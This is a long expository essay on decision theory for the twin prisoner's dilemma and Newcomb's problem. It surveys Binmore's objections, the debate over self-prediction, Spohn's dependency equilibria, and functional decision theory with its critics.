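In *Game Theory*, Binmore retells Newcomb's problem with $1 in the box that certainly contains money and either $2 or nothing in the other. The predictor, Bob, is always right. Alice's possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, just as in the prisoner's dilemma. According to Binmore, the story makes three assumptions:

1. Bob makes his move before Alice makes hers.
2. Bob knows which act she chooses.
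3. She can choose between at least two acts.

Binmore says that these assumptions in Nozick's story contradict one another, so any conclusion follows from them, including that 2 + 2 = 5.

To show this, Binmore tries to draw the game as a tree, a diagram of who moves when and what each player knows at the time. In his first tree, Alice moves first and Bob sees what she does before he fills the box, which breaks the first requirement. Since Bob can respond to her act, he has four plans rather than two. Alice's payoffs are:

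| | Bob always puts in $2 | Only if she takes one box | Only if she takes both | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice takes one box | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice takes both | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Taking both boxes isn't dominant here, because it pays less against the second plan. If Alice expects Bob to follow that plan, she should take one box.

In the second tree, Bob moves first and Alice chooses without knowing what he did. Bob now has only two options, and taking both boxes pays Alice 1 more in either case. But this tree breaks the second requirement, because Bob can't know a choice that Alice hasn't made yet. We could restore his knowledge by giving Alice only one option, but that would break the third requirement. Binmore concludes that the argument for taking one box applies to the first game and the argument for taking both applies to the second, and he sees no paradox in Alice choosing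 differently in different games.

He also considers a Bob who doesn't always predict correctly. He says we can satisfy all three requirements by adding chance moves to the second tree that sometimes prevent Alice from differing from Bob. Suppose, after Bob has moved, there is a probability *q* that a device forces Alice to match him, and otherwise she is free. Her plan matters only when she is free, and taking both boxes then pays 1 more. Planning to take both gains her 1 − *q* on average, so it is the better plan unless *q* = 1.

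Binmore's conclusion is correct for this game, but the game isn't a good model of prediction. Bob's choice matches Alice's because a device sometimes replaces her choice with a copy of his, not because he understands how she decides. Defecting is therefore the dominant act. Cooperating was dominant in the game where a referee sometimes replaced Bob's choice with a copy of Alice's. Neither game describes twins, because neither twin copies the other.

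### A twin who is certain to match

The same objection applies to twins, with a small change to the first requirement. The requirements are now that Alice and Bob choose separately, neither learning what the other has done, that they are certain to match, and that each has two acts to choose between. If they are copies of a program that uses no randomness, the program and its input already determine what both will do. If both will defect, it seems pointless to tell Alice to compare 2 with 1, because she was never going to get 2.

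A defender can reply that Binmore's second requirement is ambiguous. In a game tree, Bob knows Alice's move if he can make his own move depend on it, and he can't do that before she has moved. But we often know what people will do without having seen them do it. If you know that a friend always has coffee, you can order it for her before she arrives, even though tea is also available to her. In the same way, a predictor can study whatever will lead Alice to her choice, and a twin can share it, so neither needs to observe her choice before she makes it.

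This removes the contradiction between the first two requirements, but a defender who relies on it can't use Binmore's first tree to argue for taking one box. The matching plan in that tree responds to Alice's act itself, so Bob isn't following it if he bases his prediction on her habits instead.

The third requirement depends on what it means to have a choice. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Alan Hájek distinguishes between being certain that you won't do something and being unable to do it. Even if you are certain that you will order red wine, you are still able to order white. Fourny treats the independence of players' decisions as a strong definition of free choice. He adopts a weaker one, that a person could have acted otherwise, and considers it compatible with being predictable.

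A deterministic program may not satisfy even the weaker definition, since it couldn't have given a different output for the same input. But a chess program still compares the legal moves and plays the one it scores highest. Its code determines the move through this comparison, so the comparison isn't pointless. On this view, Alice has options as long as she hasn't yet decided what to do and will act on whatever she decides. The second condition is needed because someone can be unsure whether she is about to sneeze and still have no choice about it.

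Fourny also mentions a thought experiment by Rich Shiffrin and colleagues, in which one person makes both players' choices and takes a drug in between that erases her memory of the first. She can be confident she will choose the same way twice, but it would be odd to say she never chooses.

If Binmore's objection worked, it would also count against orthodox game theory, in which a player who is certain to be rational is certain to defect. The dominance argument would then compare defecting with an act that isn't available to her.

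### Whether a deliberating agent can predict herself

Another objection concerns Alice's own opinion about what she will do. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that someone deciding between acts shouldn't assign probabilities to them. Philosophers often summarise this as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates a weak version of the thesis, on which an agent doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong version, on which she doesn't give them probabilities at all.

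Spohn argued in 1977 that the probabilities Alice assigns to her own acts have no role in her decision. She should choose the act she likes best, and how likely she is to choose it has no bearing on how much she likes it. He also argued that we can't measure these probabilities with bets, as we can measure her confidence that it will rain. Suppose Alice prefers defecting by 1, and someone offers her a bet that she will cooperate. If the bet costs 2 and pays 4, she should take it and cooperate, because she gains 2 from the bet and loses only 1 by not defecting. If it costs 0.5 and pays 1, she would gain only 0.5, so she should refuse. Both bets have the same odds, but only the size of the gain affects her decision.

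Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers a bet on the act that an agent prefers. Suppose Alice prefers to defect and a bet pays her 10 if she does. She should be willing to pay anything up to 10 for the bet, because she can make sure that she wins. If we measure her probability of defecting by the highest price she would pay divided by the prize, it is 1. Levi thinks she should then regard defecting as her only option. Principles of rational choice, which are supposed to rule out some of a person's options, would then have nothing to rule out. He says these probabilities would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, but he doesn't say that assigning them is contradictory.

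### What this would do to the mirror argument

If Alice is certain that Bob will match her, the probability that he cooperates must equal the probability that she does. So if she can't assign a probability to her own act, she can't assign one to his. Hájek uses a twin to illustrate how far the thesis extends beyond a person's own acts. A causal decision theorist would lack the probability she needs to calculate the value of cooperating. But she could still argue that defecting yields 1 more whatever that probability is.

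The evidential version of the mirror argument seems to have a more serious problem. It uses the probability that Bob cooperates given that Alice does, which textbooks define as the probability that both cooperate divided by the probability that Alice does. If there is no probability that Alice cooperates, this definition gives no value.

Rabinowicz and Hájek both answer that a conditional probability can exist without the probabilities in the ratio usually used to define it. You can be fairly sure that you would enjoy a party if you went, without having any opinion about how likely you are to go. Frank Ramsey made the same point about deliberation in 1929. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes his view that we can have a degree of belief in a result given an act without a definite degree of belief in the act. Even Levi accepts theories that evaluate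 acts by the probabilities of their consequences given each act. The mirror argument can therefore survive the strong thesis if Alice starts from her conditional beliefs.

She has to be careful about which conditional beliefs she starts with. Rabinowicz shows that conditional probabilities in both directions can together fix the unconditional ones. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob will match her with probability 0.9, whichever act she chooses, and also that she will match him with probability 0.9, whichever act he chooses. If *a* and *b* are the probabilities that she and he cooperate, then

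*a* = 0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)

*b* = 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*)

The only solution is *a* = *b* = ½, so she has assigned a probability to her own act without meaning to. Levi makes a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem. People usually describe the predictor's accuracy as the probability of a choice given a prediction. Turning this into the probability of a prediction given a choice requires further probabilities that commit the chooser to predicting herself. He concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. Perfect twins avoid this difficulty, because with 1 in place of 0.9 and 0 in place of 0.1, both equations reduce to *a* = *b*.

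### Three critics of the thesis

Rabinowicz rejects the arguments based on bets. Alice may be willing to accept a bet that she will defect, and then defect, but that doesn't mean she would accept the bet by itself. He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but wouldn't accelerate if he had doubts about changing lanes. Levi replies that a deliberating agent has no such doubts, because she controls both parts of the plan. This may be true once Alice is choosing the bet and the act together. But her willingness to bet then shows what she would decide if someone offered her the bet, not how likely she thought it was, before the offer, that she would defect.

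Hájek gives an example of a bet that would change the confidence it is supposed to measure. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would probably lie awake worrying about it. He also objects to Levi's step from being certain that one will choose rationally to being certain which act one will choose. A rational person needn't be certain that she is rational, and even if she is, she may need time to work out which act is rational. Until she does, both acts remain open to her. Someone who saw the answer immediately wouldn't need to deliberate, so Hájek suggests that in her case it is rationality that displaces deliberation.

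He thinks we do revise these probabilities while we deliberate. If you are choosing between jobs at two universities and one raises its offer by $10,000, you will naturally think you are more likely to accept that job, even though you haven't decided.

In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), James Joyce responds to Richard Jeffrey, who had come to doubt that people in Newcomb's problem could see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce treats an agent's beliefs about her own acts as part of free choice. He argues that what she believes about an immediately available act is closely tied to what causes her to perform it. She can therefore create new evidence about what she will do, which may outweigh any earlier correlation between her acts and the state of the world. Joyce concludes that Newcomb's problem involves a real choice and is a counterexample to evidential decision theory.

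Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words. Joyce uses "belief" about one's own act for what Ramsey would have called an intention. Joyce also holds that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do, and Liu and Price think this preserves most of what Levi wanted. To show how much depends on definitions, they imagine a person whose phone tracks how likely she is to do various things. Whether she has probabilities for the acts she is deciding between depends on whether we count the phone's probabilities as hers.

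Suppose Alice reads that people with her upbringing usually defect. Joyce permits her to ignore this as evidence about what she will do. But if she is certain that Bob, her twin, will match her, she can't consistently keep it as evidence about his choice. She still believes that he will do whatever she does. The evidential calculation requires only this belief, and the dominance argument requires even less. So the disagreement about cooperating with a twin remains, whoever is right about self-prediction.

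### An act with probability zero

A more technical problem arises if defecting is the only rational act and rationality is common knowledge. Alice then knows that she is rational, so the probability that she cooperates is zero, and so is the probability that both players cooperate. The textbook formula for the probability that Bob cooperates given that she does therefore gives 0/0, which is undefined. This makes the evidential value of cooperating undefined too, so we can't say that cooperating is worth 2, as the mirror argument claims, or that it is worth less than defecting.

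The same problem would arise for defection if cooperating were the only rational act, because the evidential value of defecting would then be undefined.

Rabinowicz, following Frederic Schick, suggests that game theorists don't need to assume common belief in rationality. It may be enough that each player believes that the other is rational, believes that the other believes this about her, and so on. Alice then need not believe anything about her own rationality, so cooperating can have a positive probability. But this doesn't help if Bob is her perfect twin. If she believes that he is rational and will therefore defect, and that she will do whatever he does, she must conclude that she will defect too.

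Another solution is to allow a small chance of error. Game theorists already do this when they study what they call trembling hands, by supposing that players occasionally do something they didn't intend. They usually assume that one player's slips are independent of the other's. For twins we might assume instead that errors come from a flaw in their shared reasoning, so that both make the same mistake at once. If each player cooperates by mistake once in a hundred times, Alice's evidential values are:

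| | Chance that Bob cooperates if Alice does | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Shared errors | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Making the errors rarer brings the values in the first row closer to 0 and 1 but leaves those in the second row unchanged. Bob may also share only some of Alice's errors. If he shares a fraction *s* of them, cooperating is worth 2*s* to her and defecting is worth nearly 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is more than one-half. This threshold is lower than the earlier one of 3/4 because Bob is no longer equally likely to match either act. He almost always matches Alice when she defects, so she has little chance of getting 3.

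Allowing for error therefore restores a value, but the value depends on the kind of error. If Alice cooperates because her finger slips, she learns nothing about whether Bob's will slip too. If she cooperates because an argument convinces her, it has probably convinced him too. The second kind of error seems closer to what she is asking about when she asks what choosing to cooperate would mean. But if the agents share errors of that kind, evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, which contradicts the assumption that defecting is the only rational act. Evidential decision theorists would therefore reject the assumption that gives cooperation zero probability.

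### Dependency equilibria

Spohn later built an equilibrium concept from these conditional values. In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), he says that he had the idea 24 years earlier but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense. He returned to it because he thought that a theory of rationality that rules out cooperation among fully rational players is self-refuting.

In a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices are independent. Spohn instead starts with a probability for each cell of the table, and the cells may be correlated in any way. These probabilities form a dependency equilibrium if every act that a player might perform has the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. For Alice, this means that for every act *a* with positive probability and every alternative *a*′,

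Σ P(*b* | *a*) × u(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ P(*b* | *a*′) × u(*a*′, *b*)

where we add up over Bob's acts *b*. The same must hold for Bob.

As Spohn points out, this first definition breaks down if *a*′ has probability zero. He repairs it by considering a series of distributions in which every cell has a positive probability and which get closer and closer to the original one. The players then compare the values that their acts approach in the limit. To apply this to certain mutual cooperation, we can start with these probabilities:

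| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 0.9898 | 0.0001 |
| Alice defects | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

If Alice cooperates, Bob almost certainly does too, and her expected payoff is about 2. If she defects, Bob has probably defected too, and her expected payoff is only about 1.02. As the chance of mutual defection shrinks towards zero, and the chances of a mismatch shrink faster still, these payoffs approach 2 and 1. Mutual cooperation with certainty is therefore a dependency equilibrium, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium.

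There are many other dependency equilibria. Spohn gives a formula that yields one for every probability *x* with which each player might cooperate. In these equilibria, Bob cooperates with probability (1 + *x*)/2 if Alice does and *x*/2 if she doesn't, and each player's expected payoff is 1 + *x*. When *x* is one-half, for example, Bob matches either act with probability 3/4, the threshold at which Alice's two acts are equally good. Both players certainly defect when *x* is 0 and certainly cooperate when *x* is 1. No dependency equilibrium gives either player a higher expected payoff than mutual cooperation does.

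Spohn accepts the mirror argument's conclusion but thinks the argument is too quick. He says it can't rule out mutual defection because it lacks a theory of rationality from which cooperation would follow. This is a fair criticism, but his dependency equilibria don't rule out mutual defection either. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, and he notes that every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. His definition makes cooperation rationally permissible, but to show that Alice should cooperate, we would still need a reason for players to aim for the best equilibrium. His account has the advantage of applying to games in which the players' positions differ, where it is unclear what matching would mean.

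Spohn also considers the objection that dependency equilibria are "causal nonsense" because Alice's act seems to depend on Bob's and his on hers, which would be a causal loop. He again answers that a common cause may have shaped both players' decision situations, meaning their beliefs, desires and intentions. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, keeps the assumption that the players' choices are causally independent and drops only the assumption that they are probabilistically independent.

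That deals with the loop, but Spohn's story raises another difficulty. He says the players are free to maintain the link between their decisions or to break it and defect. If Alice can break the link alone, she can get 3 by defecting while Bob cooperates. If Bob always breaks it when she does, breaking the link is just another act on which they match. Spohn says a fuller model would represent the players' decision situations as well as their acts, but he only outlines it here.

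Spohn denied that agents have probabilities for their own acts, yet he defines a dependency equilibrium using probabilities of the players' acts. He says that the probability of a player's act can represent only what others believe about her. Alice herself needs just the conditional probabilities.

### Machines that must predict machines like themselves

Binmore's article *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) treats rational players as machines that have to predict other machines like themselves. If they do this by simulating each other, they enter an endless regress, and faster computers wouldn't help. Howard designed MIRROR to avoid this regress.

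No program, however much time it has, can correctly predict every opponent's move and then make the opposite one. If it played its own copy, each program would have to do the opposite of the other, but copies with the same input must do the same thing. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) states the more general claim that a free agent's act can't always be predicted, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she doesn't decide at random. The obvious difficulty for a forecaster is a person who hears the forecast and does the opposite, but he could still be right about her if he kept the forecast secret.

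Fourny makes a related point about forecasts that people hear, which are correct only if they still come true after people react to them. If Alice and Bob each want to do the opposite of what they expect the other to do, no forecast that they will act alike can be correct. If each wants to do the same as the other, a forecast of either mutual cooperation or mutual defection would come true, and simulation alone gives them no way to settle on one.

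Identical machines can escape the regress because they don't have to simulate each other. If each program's input includes the fact that the other machine has the same program and input, each program can infer that their outputs will match before computing either one. It can then compare the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, 2 and 1, and stop. A program that uses dominance reasoning can also stop, since defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. The regress affects only players who try to find out what the other will do before they act, which neither argument requires in the prisoner's dilemma.

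A program that can reason about itself may face the zero-probability problem in another form. If it can prove from its own code that it will defect, it must still evaluate cooperating, which it has proved it won't do. Small chances of error don't help, because a correct proof rules them out. Functional decision theorists have to explain how the program can reason about an output it can't produce.

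## The functional decision theorists' reply and its critics

Functional decision theorists agree that Alice should cooperate with her twin, Bob. They think she is choosing the output of her decision procedure wherever it is used, and Bob uses it too. Their argument doesn't depend on her act being evidence that Bob will cooperate. Much of the criticism concerns what it could mean for a decision procedure to give an output that it doesn't give.

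### The psychological twin

Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. It uses Lewis's payoffs, with dollars standing for utility. The twins sit in separate rooms and can't communicate, but both know they reason the same way from the same considerations.

Two causal decision theorists would each defect and leave with $1,000. A functional decision theorist treats her reasoning as shared with her twin and asks what it should conclude. She gets $1,000,000 if it leads to cooperation and $1,000 if it leads to defection, so she cooperates.

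With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Alice would go through these steps:

1. She draws a diagram of what depends on what. As well as her act and Bob's, it has a node for the output of the procedure they share, given the information they share.
2. She draws an arrow from this node to her act and another to Bob's. No arrow connects the two acts.
3. She sets the node to "cooperate", works out everything that follows from it in the diagram, and leaves the rest as it was. Both players cooperate, so she gets 2.
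4. She sets the node to "defect" and does the same. Both players defect, so she gets 1.
5. She performs the act with the higher payoff.

Alice doesn't need to know what her procedure will output before she begins, because the procedure produces its output by going through these steps. The procedure does need to contain a description of itself, but a program can do this with the same kind of quotation trick that Howard used in MIRROR.

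This would justify the mirror argument's unstated assumption that Alice's choice settles which of the two matching outcomes will occur, because she would be choosing the output of a procedure that both players use. Critics deny that she is choosing this output.

### Evidence, causes and shared procedures

The three decision theories all recommend the act with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about what to suppose when evaluating an act. Yudkowsky and Soares use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do* operator to show the difference. To apply *do*(X = *x*), we set X to *x*, update everything downstream of X, and leave everything else alone. If V is Alice's payoff and *a* is an act, the expected utilities are:

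- Evidential: E(V | act = *a*)
- Causal: E(V | *do*(act = *a*))
- Functional: E(V | *do*(output of her procedure = *a*))

The causal calculation still favours defecting by 1, because Bob's act isn't downstream of Alice's. The other two both favour cooperating.

Functional decision theorists don't believe that anything passes between the two rooms. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators that are both adding 6288 and 1048. Each shows 7336, and neither affects the other. They say that the two displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. The calculators needn't have a common history, since humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic separately. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies down what a calculator shows, for example, her note depends on the same sum. But if two calculators both happen to be pink, their colors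 aren't subjunctively dependent, because if one had been green, the other would still have been pink.

So Alice has to know why Bob usually matches her, not just how often. Suppose he uses her procedure with probability *s*, and otherwise acts in a way that doesn't depend on it. Cooperating gains her 1 when he shares her procedure, because she gets 2 instead of 1, and loses her 1 when he doesn't. She should therefore cooperate only if *s* is above one-half. If they match nine times in ten purely because the same upbringing affected each of them separately, *s* is zero. A functional decision theorist would then defect, while an evidential one might still cooperate.

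*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses a simpler rule. If two agents' decisions are 80% correlated, and one agent's procedure outputs cooperation, the other cooperates with probability 0.8. With our payoffs, cooperating is then worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. These are the evidential values for *q* = 0.8, but a functional decision theorist can use them only if the correlation comes from the shared procedure.

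The two theories differ more sharply in a blackmail case. There is a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She writes to you in only two cases: you have no termites and will pay her $1,000 when you get the letter, or you have termites and won't pay. The letter arrives. Paying is now proof that you have no termites, so the evidential theory recommends it. The tickle defence doesn't change this, because the theory recommends paying even if you know your own desires perfectly. But paying doesn't remove termites. If 1% of houses have them, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and people who would refuse lose $10,000. Functional decision theorists refuse, because their procedure affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites.

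Evidential and functional decision theory both recommend cooperating in the twin dilemma, so we can't use it to decide which theory is better. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, make the same point about Newcomb's problem. They think evidential decision theory is flawed, but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show this, because other theories, including functional decision theory, give the same verdict there.

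### Two runs of one program

The case for functional decision theory is strongest when Alice and Bob are two runs of one deterministic program, on separate machines with the same input. Their choices are causally independent, but not probabilistically or logically independent.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal decision theorists ignore the logical connection. They say that to ask what Alice would get if she cooperated while Bob defected, we have to change her act while holding fixed what her decision function does. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336.

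Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that causal decision theorists don't imagine any such thing. When they ask what would happen if you took one box, they imagine that your decision function outputs taking one box. A causal theorist can apply this to the two machines. Alice's machine could have run a different program, one that cooperates, while Bob's machine still ran this one. So there is a consistent situation in which she cooperates and he defects, even though two correct runs of the same program couldn't produce it.

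*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which puts the theories into a common mathematical form, supports the causal theorist on one point. In a physical causal model, Alice's choice has no effect on Bob's policy (his rule for choosing), even if she chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. To get cooperation, we have to treat his policy as a logical consequence of hers, which would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

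The causal theorist can also give different advice at different times. If someone is going to copy Alice's program tomorrow, she should rewrite it today so that it cooperates, because the change will cause both copies to cooperate. Once the copies exist, each should defect. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory that advises people to stop following it can't be correct. The philosopher William MacAskill sees no conflict. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he proposes judging acts and characters separately, each by its own effects. Defecting can then be the right act even if it is better to be a cooperative person, as it would be if other people could tell what you were like or you expected to face more dilemmas. But this gives Alice no reason to cooperate if she is already in the room and nobody will ever learn what she did.

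### Answers to the earlier objections

Functional decision theorists can let Binmore reserve the name "prisoner's dilemma" for games between uncorrelated players. Their diagram keeps the payoffs and rules and adds only the fact that Bob runs the same decision procedure as Alice. If Bob is instead a causal decision theorist, the payoffs and rules are the same, but the diagram has no arrow from Alice's procedure to his act, so she defects. Functional decision theorists can also grant much of what Binmore says about a one-player game, since a single procedure determines both twins' acts, although each twin still cares only about her own payoff.

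Functional decision theorists answer the charge that correlation isn't influence by arguing that some correlations would survive a change in Alice's decision and others wouldn't. They agree with causal theorists that the smoker should smoke, because her gene doesn't depend on her decision, but they disagree about the twin. Levinstein and Soares (2020) present the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* as a way to keep what is right in each of its rivals. They argue that Alice controls her algorithm, since she is free to cooperate or defect, and therefore controls Bob's, because it is the same algorithm.

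This argument doesn't establish that Alice controls what a mathematical function yields. She may control only which act she performs, just as someone who writes down the answer to a sum controls what is on her paper but not what the sum comes to. A functional decision theorist could correctly reply that in a program that works properly, the act must match the function's output. But that doesn't establish which of the two Alice controls, and Bob has just as good a claim to control both.

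The answer does deal with the familiar worry that once Alice becomes confident that Bob will cooperate, she should defect and get 3. Discussing Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent keeps using the same diagram. To consider defecting, Alice has to suppose that the shared procedure outputs defection, in which case Bob defects too. Her confidence that he will cooperate comes from expecting the procedure to output cooperation.

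Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that a predictable agent has no real alternatives by arguing that causal theorists are in the same position. A deterministic agent can perform only one physical act, just as a function has only one output for a given input. Causal theorists still advise her to imagine performing other acts and compare the results. So any principled objection to controlling the output of a procedure would also count against controlling an act. Functional decision theory also avoids the evidential theorist's problem of dividing by zero, because Alice can set the node to "cooperate" even if she is certain that she will defect.

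They also give an example in which allowing for small errors doesn't help the evidential theorist. She must take either $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. If she is certain to take the $1 unless a ray hits her, then taking the $100 would mean that one had, so she takes the $1.

The comparison with causal theorists isn't exact, however. We can consistently describe a world in which the past was slightly different and a deterministic machine did something else, but not one in which the same function returns a different value for the same input.

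### Death in Damascus

Levinstein and Soares rest their defence on cases other than the twin dilemma, because people's intuitions about those cases are less divided. In one of them, Death meets you in Damascus and tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. You value your life at $1,000 and can flee to Aleppo for $1. Death chose a city yesterday by predicting where you would be, and his predictions are never wrong.

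It seems obvious that you should stay and save the dollar, but causal decision theorists have trouble recommending this. If you are sure that you will stay, you should be sure that Death is in Damascus, and then fleeing seems to save your life. If you are sure that you will flee, staying seems to save it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* attributes to Joyce a solution in which you keep revising *p*, your probability that you will stay, until the two acts look equally good. Staying is worth 1,000(1 − *p*) and fleeing is worth 1,000*p* − 1, so you stop when *p* is 0.5005. Joyce then permits either act, although fleeing costs $1 and you will die anyway.

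Yudkowsky and Soares add an offer. For $1, you can buy a truly random coin that Death can't predict, and letting it decide where you go gives you a 50% chance of surviving. Under the causal calculation, the coin is worth nothing, because staying or fleeing already appears to give you about that chance. If you followed that calculation, you would turn down a real chance of living to save a dollar, even though you believed that you would otherwise die.

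According to Levinstein and Soares, the causal theorist's mistake is to imagine your destination changing while Death's stays the same. Functional decision theorists imagine both changing, just as they imagine Alice's and Bob's acts changing together. Anyone who finds the verdicts about Damascus and the coin compelling has some reason to imagine twins' acts changing together too.

An evidential theorist will also stay in Damascus and buy the coin, so these cases don't favour the functional theory over the evidential one. Levinstein and Soares rely on the termite letter to do that. Their full argument depends on readers rejecting the causal theory because of the Death cases and the evidential theory because of the termite letter. Schwarz doubts that causal theorists will reject their theory, since most of them don't agree that it goes wrong in cases like these. He says he knows of no case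 in which a properly stated causal theory gives a verdict that troubles him.

### When two machines compute the same function

The functional diagram has an arrow to Bob's act only if Bob runs the same procedure as Alice, or one similar enough. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about whether two physical processes run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator just like ours except that it puts a minus sign in front of a number exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same function if the foreign sign has the opposite meaning. Nothing in the machines themselves determines which interpretation is right.

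One reader of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that their states correspond one to one, and that this is all a functional decision theorist needs. We can then use whichever interpretation matters for the problem. This seems a good reply for twins, because we can tell from the payoffs which of Bob's outputs counts as cooperating. If his machine printed "defect" whenever it handed over the $2, we would relabel its output.

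MacAskill also worries that there are too many correspondences. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to correspond to Alice's procedure, supposing that her procedure had a different output would also mean supposing a different economy. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the critique, agrees that a satisfactory account of computation must rule this out. He adds that we need such an account anyway, for instance to say which physical systems are conscious, but this doesn't show that we have one.

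MacAskill also points out that a predictor doesn't have to run your algorithm. She might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. A functional decision theorist would apparently then take both boxes. Demski accepts that this may be the right answer for such crude predictors, but MacAskill thinks it undermines the theory, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. By the same reasoning, Alice in the mirror argument should cooperate with a copy of herself and perhaps with nobody else. Hofstadter's two counties in New Hampshire and California vote alike, but it is far from clear that they run the same procedure.

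Levinstein and Soares admit that they need a measure of similarity between algorithms and leave it to future work. Without one, the theory has trouble even with ordinary twins. In Yudkowsky and Soares's equation, the node stands for the output of a procedure on a particular input. If Alice's room is blue and Bob's is green, their inputs differ slightly, and the equation has a separate node for each room. Alice would presumably make the same decision in either room, but the theory doesn't yet imply that changing the output for one room also changes it for the other.

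### Supposing an output that never occurs

If Alice's program returns "defect" on a certain input, it does so as a matter of logic. To evaluate cooperating, she must suppose that it returns "cooperate" on that input, which is a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, says we have no good models for supposing impossible things.

Mathematicians often refute a claim, such as that there is a largest prime, by supposing it is true and accepting everything that follows, including contradictions. If Alice supposed in this way that her program cooperates when in fact it defects, it would follow both that Bob cooperates and that he defects, and her calculation would give no particular payoff.

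Schwarz also doubts that Alice's degrees of belief would still be probabilities. She would presumably be certain that the program returns "cooperate" while remaining certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that it doesn't.

His remaining worry is how far the supposition extends. We know fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently, but it is less clear how to suppose that a procedure gives a different output everywhere, and which of its other outputs we may then hold fixed. The blue and green rooms are a small example of this problem.

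Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is the lack of a satisfactory account of what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. Their equation requires someone to supply a diagram of the dependencies. Pearl explained how to work out causal diagrams from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for diagrams that include mathematical functions. They still think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

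But mathematicians don't know whether the twin prime conjecture is true. Alice is similarly uncertain while she is still deliberating, so she can consider what would follow from either answer. A program that has already proved that it will defect no longer has that uncertainty. If we rely on Alice's uncertainty, she also seems to be treating one output as evidence about other things, much as an evidential theorist would. Some functional decision theorists hope to replace the *do* operator with ordinary conditional probability applied to mathematical facts, but they don't yet have a definition that works for sentences known to be false.

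Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. Alice could suppose that she is the kind of agent who cooperates in this situation, which is an ordinary possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, that an agent should imagine using a different decision function. They reply that this wouldn't help, because in Newcomb's problem the agent would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts her predicts the new function. Similarly, if Alice imagines that only she is a different kind of agent, Bob still defects. If she imagines that Bob is different too, we need a reason for changing both of them, and the shared procedure was supposed to be that reason.

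Demski calls the difficulty grave and says it would seem damning if any other approach avoided it. He doesn't think any does, since an evidential theorist who is a computer program might also prove what it will do. He once argued that causal theorists have the same problem because physics is mathematics, but withdrew that argument.

MacAskill concludes that the theory is so far only a "promissory note". *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the theory is too underspecified to give real recommendations and that the recommendations it supposedly gives are implausible. These objections are in tension, but they can apply to different cases. Everyone agrees on what the theory recommends for two runs of one program with identical input, but its recommendations become less clear as the players become less alike.

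### Acts that are worse for the person who performs them

MacAskill's main example involves two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but it costs $100 to take. A predictor, now dead, simulated you to find out which box you would take, and put a bomb in the left one only if she expected you to take the right. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying she expected you to take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

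On MacAskill's reading, a functional decision theorist takes the left box, because if her procedure had output "left", it would have done so in the simulation too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must recommend the better act when you are certain of each act's outcome.

Demski replies that we should judge a way of choosing by its odds before the game begins. People disposed to take the right box almost always pay $100. People disposed to take the left box pay nothing and meet a bomb once in a trillion trillion times. He compares MacAskill's complaint to a gambler's regret after losing a bet that was overwhelmingly likely to win. But the gambler can no longer withdraw his bet, whereas the person looking at the bomb hasn't chosen yet. Demski gives a good reason to want to be disposed in advance to take the left box, but he needs a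 further argument to show that someone who sees the bomb should act on that disposition.

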